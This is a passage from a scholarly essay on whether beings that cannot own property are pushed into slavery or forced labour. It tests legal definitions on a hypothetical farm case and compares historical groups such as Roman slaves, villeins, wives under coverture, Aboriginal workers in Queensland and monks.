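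Justice O'Connor, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected that instruction. A conviction required proof that the defendant had compelled the work by using or threatening physical restraint, physical injury or legal process. She worried that a wider test would make guilt depend on the victim's state of mind and leave people unsure what was a crime. It might even criminalize a parent who got an adult child to work in the family business by threatening to withdraw affection. The victim's vulnerability mattered only in judging whether a physical or legal threat was enough to compel that particular person. For example, a threat of deportation could compel an immigrant even if a citizen would not take it seriously. The court ordered a new trial.

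Congress responded with the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, which made it a crime to obtain work through threats of "serious harm" or through a scheme meant to make someone believe that refusing would lead to such harm. A 2008 amendment specified that the harm may be psychological, financial or reputational. It must be serious enough to make a reasonable person "of the same background and in the same circumstances" keep working to avoid it.

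This partly answers O'Connor's worry, because a jury has to ask how a reasonable person in the victim's position would react, not only what the victim felt. Courts have also kept some of their earlier caution. In *Headley v. Church of Scientology International* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected a forced labour claim by a married couple who had worked for the church. The couple had many chances to leave, and the court distinguished threats from warnings of legitimate consequences, such as losing contact with relatives who stayed in the church.

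### Applying the tests to one case

Suppose a farmer feeds and houses an adult being that cannot own anything. One day he tells it to work in the fields or leave, and it has nowhere to go. He has never hit it, locked it in or kept its papers, and no law obliges him to support it. Suppose also that courts would count the being as a person, because these definitions protect only persons.

The Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery recommends asking whether there is slavery before considering any lesser wrong. On these facts there probably is not, even in Australia. The farmer profits from the being's work as an owner would, but he tells it to leave if it won't work, so he is not obviously trying to keep it. That would change if he had bought the being from its last supporter, fetched it back when it walked away, or hired it out to neighbours and kept the fee. It might also change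 if he told the being to leave while making sure that nobody else would take it in. Even then, the wording of *Siliadin* would rule out slavery unless the European judges abandoned the requirement of legal ownership.

Forced labour is a closer question. The ILO's experts would not regard the being's need to eat as a penalty, but if it has lived on the farm for years, they might regard its home as a privilege that the farmer is threatening to remove. The European judges could say, as they did about the strawberry pickers, that the farmer is exploiting its vulnerability. They would probably consider how much work he demands, too. In *Van der Mussele v. Belgium* (1983), they held that requiring a trainee lawyer to defend a client without pay was not forced labour, partly because the burden was not excessive. They could much more easily call the being's work forced if it spent twelve hours a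 day in the fields for bare board than if it swept for an hour.

If the European judges found the work forced, they would have good reason to find servitude too. The being has to live on the farmer's land and can't expect its position to improve, so its situation is closer to Siliadin's than to the seasonal pickers'. An offer of a place in another household, or a public right to food and shelter, would weaken the case for servitude. The 1956 definition of serfdom fits poorly because nothing binds the being to this farm. It would fit much better if the law required every such being to live and work with a registered supporter and forbade it to move. Debt bondage would be relevant if the farmer kept a running bill for meals and never said how much work would settle it.

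An Indian court following the 1982 ruling would probably call the work forced, since hunger leaves the being no alternative and the farmer pays it nothing. But if minimum wage law doesn't cover beings that cannot own property, the being already receives everything the law entitles it to, and Bhagwati's comparison no longer helps it. A court would then have to rely on the constitution's separate ban on *begar*.

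Under *Kozminski*, an American prosecutor would lose, because the farmer has not threatened violence or legal action. The outcome could be different if he told the being that he would have it arrested for trespassing as soon as it stepped onto the road, since that might count as using the law to force it to work.

The prosecutor would have a better chance under the act of 2000, since hunger and exposure are serious harms. The farmer would reply that he had only warned the being that his hospitality was ending, as he was entitled to do. That defence would fail if he had a duty to support the being. *Barrientos v. CoreCivic* (2020) involved a similar situation. Immigration detainees claimed that the private company running their detention centre had made them work by threatening, among other things, to withhold basic necessities, and a federal appeals court allowed their suit to proceed. The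 company was holding people who could not provide for themselves, so it could hardly claim that it supplied their necessities as a favour.

Winning in court might help the being less than it helped Siliadin. A French industrial tribunal awarded her more than €31,000 in unpaid wages, which she could use to live independently. An award to a being that cannot own property would belong to somebody else, possibly the farmer. A conviction could stop the forced labour, but the being would need another supporter as soon as it left the farm.

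## Historical records: slaves, villeins and serfs who held goods by permission

Even where the law gives a being's earnings to someone else, that person may let the being keep them. For centuries, many masters let slaves and serfs farm plots, raise cattle and save money, although all of it legally belonged to the master. Records of these arrangements help show whether holding goods by permission made people less dependent on the master who gave that permission. They cannot show that being unable to own property causes slavery, because these people were already in legal bondage.

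### The Roman peculium

Anything a Roman slave earned or received as a gift belonged to his master, but masters often let a slave manage a fund, called a peculium, as if it were his own. The *Digest*, a collection of jurists' opinions that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, has detailed rules about these funds (translated by S. P. Scott in *The Digest or Pandects*, 1932). A peculium could include land, money, claims on debtors and other slaves, who might have small funds themselves. Women who worked as weavers or ran a trade could have one too. The master didn't need to know every item in the fund, but it did not include goods the slave had stolen from him or tunics the master was bound to supply.

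Suppose a Roman slave called Stichus runs a bakery. The bakery and its cash are worth 100, and Stichus owes his master 30 and a miller 90. The miller can't enforce a debt against a slave, so he sues the master. The court first deducts the master's 30, because it presumes he would have collected before any other creditor. The miller gets the other 70, and he can sue again for the missing 20 if the bakery recovers. He can't claim the rest of the master's wealth unless the flour went to the master's own use.

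A master could not escape this liability by telling people not to deal with his slave. The jurists discuss a shop notice that forbids all business with "my slave Januarius" and conclude that it blocks one kind of lawsuit but not a claim on the peculium. Owners still benefited from the upper limit on their liability. *Callistus's Case* (Zwalve) describes a creditor who wrote to the emperor in 222 because a slave's owner refused to pay more than the peculium contained. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci) describes the arrangement as an indirect route to limited liability, the protection that shareholders have today. Some modern scholars have proposed a similar fund for AI systems.

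These rules protected the miller much better than they protected Stichus. If the master emptied the fund to cheat creditors, he still had to pay them, but Stichus had no claim of his own. The jurists credited the loss to the fund when a fellow slave stole from the bakery, but not when the master did. The master could end the peculium whenever he liked. A slave who ran away lost the power to manage his fund freely, so he could hardly live on it somewhere else.

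Many masters respected their slaves' holdings. Pliny the Younger wrote that he let his slaves make a kind of will and treated it as binding, provided the goods stayed within his household. But some historians think that many slaves needed their peculium to meet their basic needs, in which case it saved the master money on their upkeep. A large number of slaves probably had no peculium at all.

A slave with a large peculium could offer to buy his freedom with it. The master already owned the money, but he might still accept, because the hope of buying freedom gave the slave a reason to work hard and save, and the price would help to pay for a younger replacement. The freed slave kept whatever was left in the peculium unless the master took it away, but he could not sue people who owed money to it until the master transferred that right to him.

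The bargain usually depended on the master's word. In AD 61, a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of Rome. The historian Tacitus gave two possible motives, one of which was that Pedanius had agreed on a price for the slave's freedom and then refused to release him. A century later, the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus gave a remedy to slaves whose masters were willing to sell them. Such a slave could find an outsider to buy him with money the slave had supplied, and if the buyer then refused to free him, the slave could take the buyer before a magistrate.

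### A price the master could not raise

In Spanish America, slaves turned the same kind of savings into a more secure claim. Under the custom of coartación, a slave and master agreed on a price for the slave's freedom, often before a court, and the slave paid a substantial part of it at once. From then on the price was fixed, and the slave was called a *coartado*.

For example, a seamstress in Havana might have a price of 500 pesos and pay 100 of it. If her market value then rose to 700, she would still owe only 400. If her master sold her, the buyer would take over the same terms. If he hired her out, she would be entitled to a share of the fee, on the reasoning that she now owned part of herself. She could also look for a new master without giving a reason, whereas an ordinary slave had to prove severe abuse.

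Spanish law, like Roman law, gave a slave's possessions to the master. In Cuba, slaves came to hold savings by custom, because they kept petitioning courts and the courts usually upheld their claims. The governor put the custom into a formal regulation in 1842, over the masters' protests. Masters often blocked slaves who tried to use their right to change owners, and in 1871 another governor took that right away from rural slaves. A mother's down payment on her freedom did not cover her child, because the courts came to treat the status it gave her as strictly personal.

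Some coartados chose not to make the last payment. A master still had to support a slave who had paid most of her price, so she could keep her share of the fees and a secure place to live. These slaves apparently valued an enforceable claim to upkeep and part of their earnings more than full freedom with nobody obliged to feed them. But only a small fraction of slaves gained their freedom through coartación, and town slaves with a trade had a much better chance than field hands. In Brazil, where masters usually chose who could start paying, slaves seem to have gained no special rights until they had paid everything.

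### Villeins and the custom of the manor

An English villein was an unfree peasant who held land from a lord in return for labour and dues and could not leave without the lord's permission. In legal theory, whatever he acquired belonged to the lord. Around 1280 the abbot of Burton told his villeins that they owned nothing but their bellies.

The king's judges nevertheless treated a villein as a free man in his dealings with almost everyone except his lord. He could sue a neighbour who stole his cow. If he sold the cow before the lord seized it, the buyer could keep it. So a villein had most of the rights he needed to buy and sell, but the law did not protect his goods from his lord, the most powerful person in his life.

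Manorial custom gave villeins some of the protection that the law did not. The manor court was the lord's court, but the tenants declared what the custom was, and a clerk wrote it down. Custom commonly settled how many days' work each holding owed and let a son take over his father's land for a payment. When a villein died, the lord typically took only his best animal, although in theory he could have taken them all. Lords also had practical reasons for restraint, since villeins often ploughed the lord's fields with their own oxen, and seizing the oxen would have damaged his harvest.

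Of the exceptions to the first step, the villein is closest to the being that lives on possessions its neighbours respect by custom. He fed his family from land he did not own, and he didn't need a new act of kindness each year to stay there. In return, he had to work for the lord. If the lord broke the custom, the royal courts would not normally hear the villein's complaint.

Buying freedom posed the same problem for villeins as for Roman slaves. The twelfth-century legal treatise *Glanvill* held that a villein could not buy his freedom with his own money, because it already belonged to his lord, so an outsider had to buy it for him. Later lords often accepted the villein's money. After the Black Death, when tenants were scarce, villeins could bargain harder, and by 1500 personal villeinage had largely died out. Their landholdings survived as copyhold, so called because the tenant's proof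 was a copy of the entry in the manor court's roll. In the later fifteenth century, the royal courts began to protect copyholders even against their lords.

### Land in the lord's name

Some Russian serfs did business on a much larger scale than English villeins, and with less legal protection. Many lords preferred cash dues to labour and let serfs travel to earn the money. At Ivanovo, an estate of the Sheremetev family, serfs built up textile works and employed other serfs in them. Savva Morozov, a serf weaver on another estate, bought his family's freedom in 1820 for 17,000 roubles, and his descendants became some of the richest manufacturers in Russia.

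Until 1848, a landlord's serf could not hold land in his own name. If he paid 1,000 roubles for a meadow, the deed named his lord as the buyer. A lord who lived on his serfs' dues had good reason to leave the meadow alone, because taking it could ruin the serf and reduce what he paid. But an heir who was short of cash might sell it, and the serf would have no deed in his own name to show a court.

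In March 1848, Tsar Nicholas I allowed serfs to buy land in their own names if their lords agreed. The reform gave them no way to sue for land they had already bought in a lord's name. Until serfdom was abolished in 1861, a serf could legally own land and still belong to his lord, so the capacity to own property did not release serfs from bondage.

### Hogs, wagons and witnesses in Georgia

American slave codes did not allow slaves to own anything. Under the *Civil Code of the State of Louisiana* of 1825, everything a slave possessed belonged to the master, and a slave could make no contract except one concerning his own emancipation. The code did recognise a peculium, meaning whatever money or movable goods the master chose to let him have. This was unusual, and according to *The Bifurcated Romanist Tradition of Slavery in Louisiana*, the state's slave law drew on continental European forms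 that were not in common use elsewhere in the United States. South Carolina's stricter code of 1740 forbade slaves to raise horses, cattle or hogs for their own benefit and authorised others to seize the animals.

In practice, slaves often held property even though the law barred them from owning anything. In 1871 Congress set up the Southern Claims Commission to compensate Southerners who had stayed loyal to the Union and lost supplies to its army. Its officials did not expect many claims from former slaves, because they assumed that people who were themselves property could not have owned any. In Liberty County, Georgia, where Union cavalry had stripped the plantations in December 1864, they allowed 91 of the 205 claims that former slaves filed. Penningroth (1997), in *Slavery, Freedom, and Social Claims to Property among African Americans*, used the testimony to work out how slaves had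 come to own hogs, wagons and horses. The successful claimants asked for $332 on average and received $133.

Slaves in the low country were able to acquire property mainly because of the task system. A planter gave each slave a fixed job for the day, such as splitting a hundred rails, and the slave's time was his own once he finished. Morgan (1983), in *The Ownership of Property by Slaves in the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Low Country*, quotes a former field hand who said that an industrious man could finish by noon or soon after. Slaves used the time to grow corn and rice or make wooden pails for sale, then bought chickens and eventually acquired cattle and horses. More than half of the 89 successful claimants in Morgan's count had been field hands, so ownership was not limited to a privileged few. But drivers, the slaves who assigned the tasks, did especially well because other slaves had to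 help with their crops.

Slaves had no deeds to prove what they owned, so according to Penningroth they relied on being seen with their possessions. They kept animals and grain in open yards between the cabins, showed new purchases to their neighbours, and drove their wagons to church on Sundays. Relatives gave livestock publicly at weddings, which helped a wife show later that a pig was hers. A witness named Samson Bacon said he had never heard a neighbour's master claim the neighbour's horse, because the neighbour had been riding it back and forth for too long.

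Masters gained from the arrangement because slaves who grew their own food cost less to feed, and a planter could discipline them by threatening to take away their land or free time. Most claimants said that their masters never interfered with their goods. Joseph Bacon, one of the claimants, knew that he had no legal right to his property, but thought that "a master who would take property from his slaves would have a hard time". But William Gilmore, a former house slave, recalled that masters would not let slaves talk of their rights. Some slaves hardly ever bought or sold anything without asking the master's advice, which suggests that they didn't feel entirely secure.

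The testimony probably makes these holdings look safer than they were. Claimants wanted compensation, so they had reason to overstate what they had lost and little reason to mention thefts or confiscations that would cast doubt on their ownership. Slaves in the county could also acquire property more easily than those on most Southern plantations, who worked in gangs all day. Still, Penningroth later found that slaves held property in many parts of the South, and that both black and white people informally recognised their ownership.

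### Who could take the goods away

A villein could sue an ordinary thief, but a slave relied on witnesses to protect his possessions. If everyone on the plantation knew that a grey mare was Prince's, another slave couldn't easily claim her. Witnesses were no help against soldiers who didn't care what the neighbours thought. When Paris James of Liberty County complained to the Union cavalry, an officer gave him a receipt, but other soldiers tore it up and went on taking his things. Confederate troops followed and took much of what remained.

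Custom gave some protection against the master, because he could lose labor by breaking it. The travel writer Frederick Law Olmsted, whom Morgan quotes, thought that planters rarely increased the customary tasks because their slaves might run off to the swamps together. Custom protected a plantation's slaves as a group better than it protected any one of them. On one plantation, a former slave recalled, the master gave people more work the next day if they finished early, so working fast didn't earn them any time of their own.

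A master's self-interest protected a slave's or serf's goods only while he gained more by leaving them alone. The Roman owner wanted suppliers to trust his slave's business, and the Russian lord wanted his serfs to keep paying dues. If either needed cash quickly, or an heir or creditor took his place, taking the goods could become more profitable.

Holdings could also increase a master's control. Apart from punishment, a woman who has only her rations risks very little by refusing an order. If she has spent ten years building up a herd of hogs, the master can threaten the hogs as well, and she can't take them with her if she runs away. Permission to hold property improved many people's lives without giving them the power to refuse work. It reduced their dependence most when they used their savings to buy their freedom, which usually also required the master's consent.

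The most secure holdings were those that someone other than the master could protect. A Cuban court could hold a master to the price fixed for a slave's freedom, and by the end of the fifteenth century an English copyholder could ask the king's judges to stop his lord from evicting him. With that protection, neither the slave nor the copyholder depended only on permission. The seamstress who could enforce her share of the hiring fee was still a slave, but she had acquired a small part of the capacity to own property.

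Full legal capacity alone did not make people prosperous. Penningroth compared what thirteen of the successful claimants said they had owned in 1864 with what they reported to the census in 1870, when they were free and the law protected their property. The average value of their movable goods had fallen from $385 to $119, and six reported owning nothing. The 1864 figures may be inflated, and the soldiers had caused much of the loss, but the former slaves had also lost their easy access to land. Prince Maxwell, who was working for his rations, thought freedom "hardly as good" as the old system. Peter Winn disagreed because he could now stop to rest or go for a walk, whereas as a slave he always had to finish his task first.

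## Historical records: people free in law but barred from controlling property

Legally free people provide a better test than slaves and serfs of whether being unable to control property leads to forced labour. Laws in England, Australia and the United States barred many of them from keeping their wages, renting land or spending their own money. Few of them lacked every property right, though, and most also faced other restrictions.

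### Wives under coverture

Under coverture, a wife's money, furniture and livestock became her husband's, as did any wages she earned later. She kept the title to her land, but he managed it and took the rent. The English jurist William Blackstone explained in *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture, 1765* that, in return, the husband had to provide her with "necessaries", such as food, clothing and lodging, and pay any debts she ran up to get them.

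The law was less uniform than Blackstone's summary suggests. Wealthy families often put a bride's fortune in a trust that her husband could not control, though this did not help a woman who had only her wages. Some English towns also let a married woman trade as if she were single.

A husband had a legal duty to support his wife, so she should not have had to depend on his goodwill. However, she could not sue anyone unless he joined the lawsuit, so she could hardly sue him. She had to rely on shopkeepers instead. If he left her without food, she could buy flour on his credit, and the grocer could then sue him for the price. *Agency Of Wife For Husband*, part of an old legal text, states that a husband who was wrongly failing to support his wife could not cancel this power by forbidding her to use it. A chapter called *Married Women* explains that even a wife still living with such a husband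 could get necessaries elsewhere, "as otherwise she might perish".

The grocer took most of the risk. If the husband refused to pay, the grocer might have to convince a court that the flour was a necessary and that the husband had not already provided enough. Many husbands also placed newspaper notices saying they would not pay their wives' debts. These notices did not end a husband's duty, but a cautious shopkeeper who had read one might turn the woman away.

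Leaving was risky too. Story says in *A Treatise On The Law Of Contracts* that a wife who left without sufficient cause lost her right to necessaries, but kept it if her husband threw her out, ill-treated her, or brought a prostitute into the house as his mistress. She therefore had to guess before leaving whether a judge would accept her reasons. Before 1857, a full divorce in England required an Act of Parliament, and only four women obtained one. Blackstone wrote that the courts would let a husband confine his wife for "gross misbehavior". English judges rejected that power in 1891, when they freed Emily Jackson, whose husband had seized her as she was leaving church.

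The writer Caroline Norton left her husband George in 1836, and he kept their three sons from her. He later signed an agreement to pay her an allowance, but he stopped paying the full amount after her mother left her an income. She then learned that she could not enforce the agreement, because a husband could not make a binding contract with his wife. George was also legally entitled to her earnings from her books. She told her creditors to sue him, and a coachmaker did so in 1853.

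The law also entitled a husband to his wife's services. If someone injured her, her husband could claim compensation for the housework she could no longer do, and he could sue anyone who enticed her away. But no court would order her to do housework, and rich wives had servants to do it. A husband who wanted to force his wife to work had to do so himself, by withholding money or using violence, and nobody knows how many did. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the law gave wives less than it gave some slaves, but he conceded that most husbands treated their wives far better than the law required.

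American courts were still reluctant to enforce the duty of support long after wives had gained the right to own property. The Supreme Court of Nebraska's *McGuire v. McGuire* (1953) concerned a couple who had lived on a farm for more than thirty years. Charles McGuire had land, bonds and savings worth about $200,000. Their house had no bathroom or kitchen sink, and he had given his wife Lydia almost no money or clothing for several years. She had worked in the fields and sold eggs and chickens to pay for clothes and groceries.

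A trial judge ordered Charles to pay for household improvements and a better car, and to give his wife, Lydia, $50 a month. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the order. Most of the judges disapproved of Charles's behaviour, but they held that he was legally supporting Lydia as long as the couple kept a home together, and that the family's standard of living was not a matter for the courts. Lydia could have asked for separate maintenance if she had moved out. Courts in other states took a similar position. In the Pennsylvania case *Com. ex rel. Glenn v. Glenn* (1966), judges repeated that a court would not ordinarily "reach into the home" to decide how a husband spent his earnings.

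Lydia McGuire had almost $6,000 of her own in the bank, so she could have afforded to leave. A wife under full coverture had no such savings, yet she too was most likely to succeed if she left him first and then tried to enforce her husband's duty to support her. While she stayed, the law entitled her to food but let her husband decide how well she ate.

### Protectors and stolen wages

In Queensland, officials controlled the earnings of Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders between 1939 and 1972, unless the state had exempted them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pearson v State of Queensland (No 2)* (2020) describes this system. People under it had to live on settlements under a superintendent or protector, and they needed permission to travel, marry or take a job. The state supplied their food, housing and medical care.

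When someone from a settlement worked on a cattle station, the employer was supposed to pay part of the wage directly as pocket money. The rest went to the protector, who held it in savings accounts run by the state. The worker nominally had money but, much like a child heir, needed someone else's permission to spend it.

Hans Pearson, who brought the case, was born in 1939 and grew up partly at Hopevale, a Lutheran mission. He said the rations there were flour, tea, treacle and soap, and that his family grew, caught or hunted the rest of their food. At about fifteen he started work as a stockman, and he often rode for ten to twelve hours a day. He was seldom paid directly and withdrew no more than about £10 a year from his account. Between jobs he had to work at the mission without pay. He said Aboriginal workers didn't ask about money, partly because an official might send anyone who stepped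 out of line to a settlement on Palm Island, far from their family.

Queensland exempted Pearson in early 1962. He and his wife thought the state was holding about £7,000 for him, enough for a house, and they had already picked out two in Innisfail. The local protector told him the account held only a very small sum. Once he finished the last job arranged before his exemption, employers paid him directly, and he later worked at a meatworks in Townsville for about 28 years.

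The state produced records of many more withdrawals than Pearson remembered, and his lawyers suggested that officials had made them without his knowledge, either to cover ration shortages or fraudulently. The state had publicly admitted that officials misappropriated some workers' savings, but that did not prove what had happened to Pearson's. The lawsuit also claimed that the rules allowing officials to demand unpaid work on settlements had authorised slavery, contrary to British anti-slavery laws that still applied in Queensland. The two sides settled before trial, so no court ruled on Pearson's account or the slavery claim.

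Queensland agreed to pay 190 million Australian dollars, on top of the $56.5 million it had paid under an earlier reparations scheme. Legal costs and the litigation funder's commission took about 27 per cent of the settlement, which left an average of roughly $11,600 for each of the 11,948 workers covered. About 71 per cent of the claims were on behalf of people who had died.

Western Australia had a similar history. Wilson (2023) reports in *State Sanctioned Wage Theft* that its government could withhold up to 75 per cent of an Aboriginal worker's pay. Employers gave many workers rations instead of wages. The Federal Court of Australia's *Street v State of Western Australia* (2024) concerned Mervyn Street, who said he had started work on cattle stations at about ten and received no wages until his thirties. Some workers bought necessities on credit at the station store and never received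 the money they had earned. Children in state and church institutions worked in laundries and on farms before and after school.

The settlement provided up to $180.4 million, including $15.4 million for legal costs, and came to $16,500 for each eligible worker. The judge approved it because the claims might well have failed at trial, but said it was nowhere near full compensation. The state premier apologised in parliament and said many of these workers had faced a threat of violence.

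The Northern Territory settlement was the largest of the three. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Settlement reached in NT historical wages class action*, Australian law between 1933 and 1971 allowed employers there to pay Aboriginal workers much less than other workers, and sometimes nothing. Shine Lawyers' *Settlement for thousands of stolen wages workers in the Northern Territory* puts the total at up to $202 million, including $22 million for costs. *Court OKs stolen wages settlement, holds off on ‘eye-watering’ fees* (Caulfield, 2024) reported that a court approved the settlement in November 2024.

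The Conversation's *The new Mabo* says that tens of thousands of Aboriginal people worked on cattle stations between the 1880s and the 1970s, and that the beef industry could not have survived without them. In Queensland, the state provided food and housing, but this did little to protect Aboriginal workers from forced labour. The officials who handed out rations also assigned the work, held the wages and decided who could leave, so a worker who wanted to complain about one of them usually had to complain to another.

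### California's Act of 1850

California's first constitution banned slavery, but in April 1850 the legislature passed an Act for the Government and Protection of Indians, which made it easy to obtain Native people's labour without paying them.

Any resident citizen could complain that an able-bodied Native person with no means of support was loitering, begging or spending time where people sold liquor. If a local magistrate agreed that the person was a vagrant, he had to hire them out to the highest bidder within a day, for up to four months. After expenses, the money went to the worker's family or to a county fund. A white person could also pay a Native prisoner's fine and make the prisoner work it off. Horace Bell, who lived in Los Angeles in the 1850s, recalled in a colourful memoir that officials arrested drunken Native workers every weekend and sold their labour to vineyard owners for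 the week. He said the owners paid the workers their share in brandy, which put many of them back in custody by the next weekend.

The act also let settlers take custody of Native children, with a magistrate's approval and the supposed consent of the parents or friends. The settler could keep the child's earnings until the age of eighteen for boys and fifteen for girls. He had to feed and clothe the child, and the minimum fine for neglect was $10. But the act did not allow a court to convict a white man on the evidence of Native witnesses alone, so a settler who starved a child might go unpunished if only Native people had witnessed it. In 1860 the legislature let settlers keep some boys until they were twenty-five and extended the system to many adults. It repealed these arrangements in 1863.

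The act required landowners to let Native people stay in their villages and go on supporting themselves, so in principle they had somewhere to live without depending on anyone's kindness. Settlers often ignored this requirement, and in 1852 the United States Senate rejected treaties that would have reserved millions of acres for California's tribes.

California is a poor test of dependence alone, because settlers and militias also killed thousands of Native people in these years, and kidnappers sold children whose parents they had murdered. But the vagrancy rule shows how a legislature can turn dependence into forced labour. A magistrate could sell a penniless man's labour whether or not the man had agreed to work for food on harsh terms.

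### Mississippi's Black Code

In November 1865, seven months after the Civil War effectively ended, Mississippi passed laws for people newly freed from slavery. These laws allowed them to own movable property, to sue and to keep their wages, but barred them from renting land outside incorporated towns, which meant they could not rent farmland. Very few could afford to buy a farm, and most had to work for white landowners.

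They also needed written proof of a home or a job by January 1866. Anyone who signed a contract for the year and left early without good cause lost all the wages earned so far. A man earning $10 a month who left at the end of August would lose $80. Any white person could arrest him and return him to his employer for a reward of $5 plus ten cents a mile, and a neighbour who knowingly hired him away could be fined.

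An adult without a job counted as a vagrant and could be fined up to $50, or five months' pay at $10 a month. If he couldn't pay within five days, the sheriff hired him out to whoever would pay the fine in return for the shortest period of work. His last employer had first claim on him. Freed people also had to pay an annual tax to support Black paupers, and failure to pay was treated as evidence of vagrancy. Courts could apprentice children whose parents were too poor to support them, and the children's former owners had priority.

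The federal Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to lease and own land, and Mississippi soon repealed most of its code. Still, the code shows that the capacity to own property does not by itself prevent forced labour. Freed people's right to their wages even gave employers a new hold over them, since a labourer who walked away could lose most of a year's pay. The Greek strawberry pickers also stayed partly because they would have lost pay by leaving.

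### Asking to become a slave

In the 1850s, several Southern states passed laws that let free Black people choose an owner and become slaves. Defenders of slavery publicised the resulting petitions as proof that Black people were better off with masters. The petitions might also seem to support Schwitzgebel's remark, since they look like cases of free people becoming slaves because they couldn't support themselves.

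In *Family Bonds* (2015), Ted Maris-Wolf studied more than a hundred free Black Virginians who proposed to enslave themselves, and in some cases their children, between 1854 and 1864. He found that they were mainly trying to stay in their communities. Since 1806, Virginia had required most newly freed people to leave the state within a year or risk being sold back into slavery. Officials enforced the rule only occasionally, but it became frightening when a grand jury decided to act. A freed woman married to a slave had to leave her husband, break the law by staying, or ask a court to let her become the slave of someone nearby.

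Emily West's *Family or Freedom* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider South. Many petitioners had enslaved spouses or children, and often asked to belong to the same owner. Some were also influenced by poverty, debt or fear of expulsion. In 1859, for example, Arkansas ordered free Black people to leave by the end of the year or face enslavement. White lawyers and prospective owners usually drafted the petitions, so a claim that someone was tired of freedom may show only what a judge wanted to hear. Both historians therefore rely on other evidence about the petitioners' families.

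Free Black Virginians could own land and keep their wages, so these petitions are not evidence about people who cannot own property. About 58,000 free Black people lived in the state in 1860, and many were very poor. If poverty alone had driven people to seek owners, far more than about a hundred would have done so. The petitioners could own property, but the legislature had forced a harsh choice on them by leaving them free to go anywhere except where their families were.

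### Monks and nuns

Monks and nuns seem to refute the idea that people who cannot own property become slaves. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict forbids a monk to own anything, even a book or a pen. The abbot gives him what he needs and inspects the beds for hidden possessions. In medieval England, the law treated a man who had taken his final vows as dead for most purposes. His heirs inherited his property, he could not sue in his own name, and whatever he earned belonged to the monastery.

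Benedict also prescribed several hours of manual labour a day for monks, and a monk who refused an order could be isolated from the others or beaten. Medieval monks could not freely leave after taking their vows. F. Donald Logan describes in *Runaway Religious in Medieval England* (1996) how superiors could ask the king's officers to arrest a monk who had run away. A medieval monk thus had few of the legal protections one might expect to distinguish him from a slave.

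Consent is the most obvious difference. A novice spent about a year in the monastery before taking his vows, and during that time he heard the whole Rule read several times and could leave whenever he wanted. A vow made this way resembles the contract for lifelong slavery that Nozick was willing to enforce. Ellerman would reject any claim that the vow made the monk someone's instrument. Consent can't explain every case, because medieval parents also gave young children to monasteries. One such boy, Gottschalk, later a theologian, persuaded a church council in 829 to release him, but his abbot appealed.

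Monks also differed from slaves in who benefited from their work. A slave's labour enriched an owner who lived by different rules, whereas monks in principle worked to maintain their own community, under an abbot who had taken the same vow of poverty and whom they had usually elected. In practice, rich abbots often lived much better than their monks, and some kings appointed outsiders to collect a monastery's income. A monk who became too old or ill to work still had a right to his place. Someone who must feed his dependents anyway and cannot keep the profit from their work gains little by threatening to withhold food.

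Modern monks and nuns can also leave, and civil courts in most countries would no longer have them brought back. Under the Catholic Church's current code of law, issued in 1983, whatever members of a religious order earn by their work still belongs to the order, and some members lose the capacity to own anything. The order must supply what they need. Anyone who leaves has no right to payment for past work, though the order should treat them fairly.

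Augustine Wirth, a monk who had earned royalties from his books, died with money in his possession, and his order claimed it. In *Order of St. Benedict v. Steinhauser* (1914), the United States Supreme Court ruled for the order. The Court reasoned that his agreement to monastic poverty had not illegally deprived him of his liberty, because he could have left the order whenever he liked.

Unpaid work in a convent could be very different for people who had not taken vows. In Ireland's Magdalene laundries, nuns who owned nothing supervised women and girls who washed clothes without wages. The two groups often lived under one roof. Most of the nuns had chosen to be there, but courts, relatives and priests had sent many of the women and girls, and many remembered locked doors. A government inquiry led by Martin McAleese reported in 2013 that about 10,000 women and girls had entered the laundries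 since 1922.

### Five features compared

The table compares these groups with the Roman slave, who might manage a peculium, and the English villein. "Exit" means being able to leave a supporter, employer or institution without being punished or losing everything one needs to live.

| Status | Capacity to own | Enforceable support | Exit | Custody of wages | Standing in court | Forced labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
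| Roman slave | None | Very weak | No | Master | Very little | Yes |
| English villein | Yes, except against the lord | None, but custom usually secured his land | Only with the lord's permission | Villein in practice, lord in theory | Yes, but rarely against the lord | Yes, usually within customary limits |
| Wife under coverture | Very little without a trust | Yes, but weak while the couple lived together | Legally and financially risky | Husband | Usually only with her husband | In some households |
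| Aboriginal worker in Queensland | Under official control | Rations and housing, with little means of enforcing them | Only with permission or an exemption | Protector | Weak in practice | Yes, on settlements |
| Native Californian bound under the 1850 Act | Little in practice | Food and clothing for children, rarely enforced | No, until the term ended | Employer, custodian or county | Very weak against white people | Yes |
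| Freed person in Mississippi, 1865 | Yes, but no renting of rural land | Almost none | Not before the contract ended | Worker, who lost them by leaving early | Yes, with limits | Often |
| Free Black Virginian before petitioning | Yes | Very little | Yes, but many had no right to stay | Worker | Yes, but not as a witness against white people | Not usually |
| Medieval monk after final vows | None | Yes, from the monastery | No | Monastery | Only through the monastery | Not usually regarded as such |
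| Modern monk or nun | Little or none | Yes, from the order | Yes | Order | Yes | No, if free to leave |

Forced labour is most closely associated with being unable to leave. Every group in the table that clearly did forced labour faced punishment or ruin for leaving. Medieval monks could not leave either, but they had usually agreed to this as adults after a trial period, and their superiors could not lawfully keep the profits from their work.

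Whether people can own property is a much poorer guide to whether they are forced to work. Freed people in Mississippi could own their wages and still had to work for employers they wanted to leave, while a modern nun may own nothing and do no forced labour. In cases of forced labour, someone else often controls the worker's wages, but whether that control leads to forced labour seems to depend on who benefits from it. A protector or a husband could spend the money on things the worker had never agreed to.

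A promise of support is also not enough by itself. Monasteries and Queensland's settlements both fed people who had no money of their own, but the settlements could also demand work that residents had not agreed to, and residents had nobody independent to complain to. A right to sue would have helped only if the court was willing to listen. Freed people in Mississippi could sue, but state law required judges to send them back to their employers.

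The table can't show which restriction did the most harm. Legislatures that wanted cheap labour usually imposed several at once, mostly on people they considered racially inferior, and racism might have led to forced labour even under different property laws. When Queensland exempted Hans Pearson, he gained control of his future wages and the freedom to choose his employer at about the same time, so nobody can tell from his life which mattered more.

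## Natural experiments: changes in land, exit and the right to own

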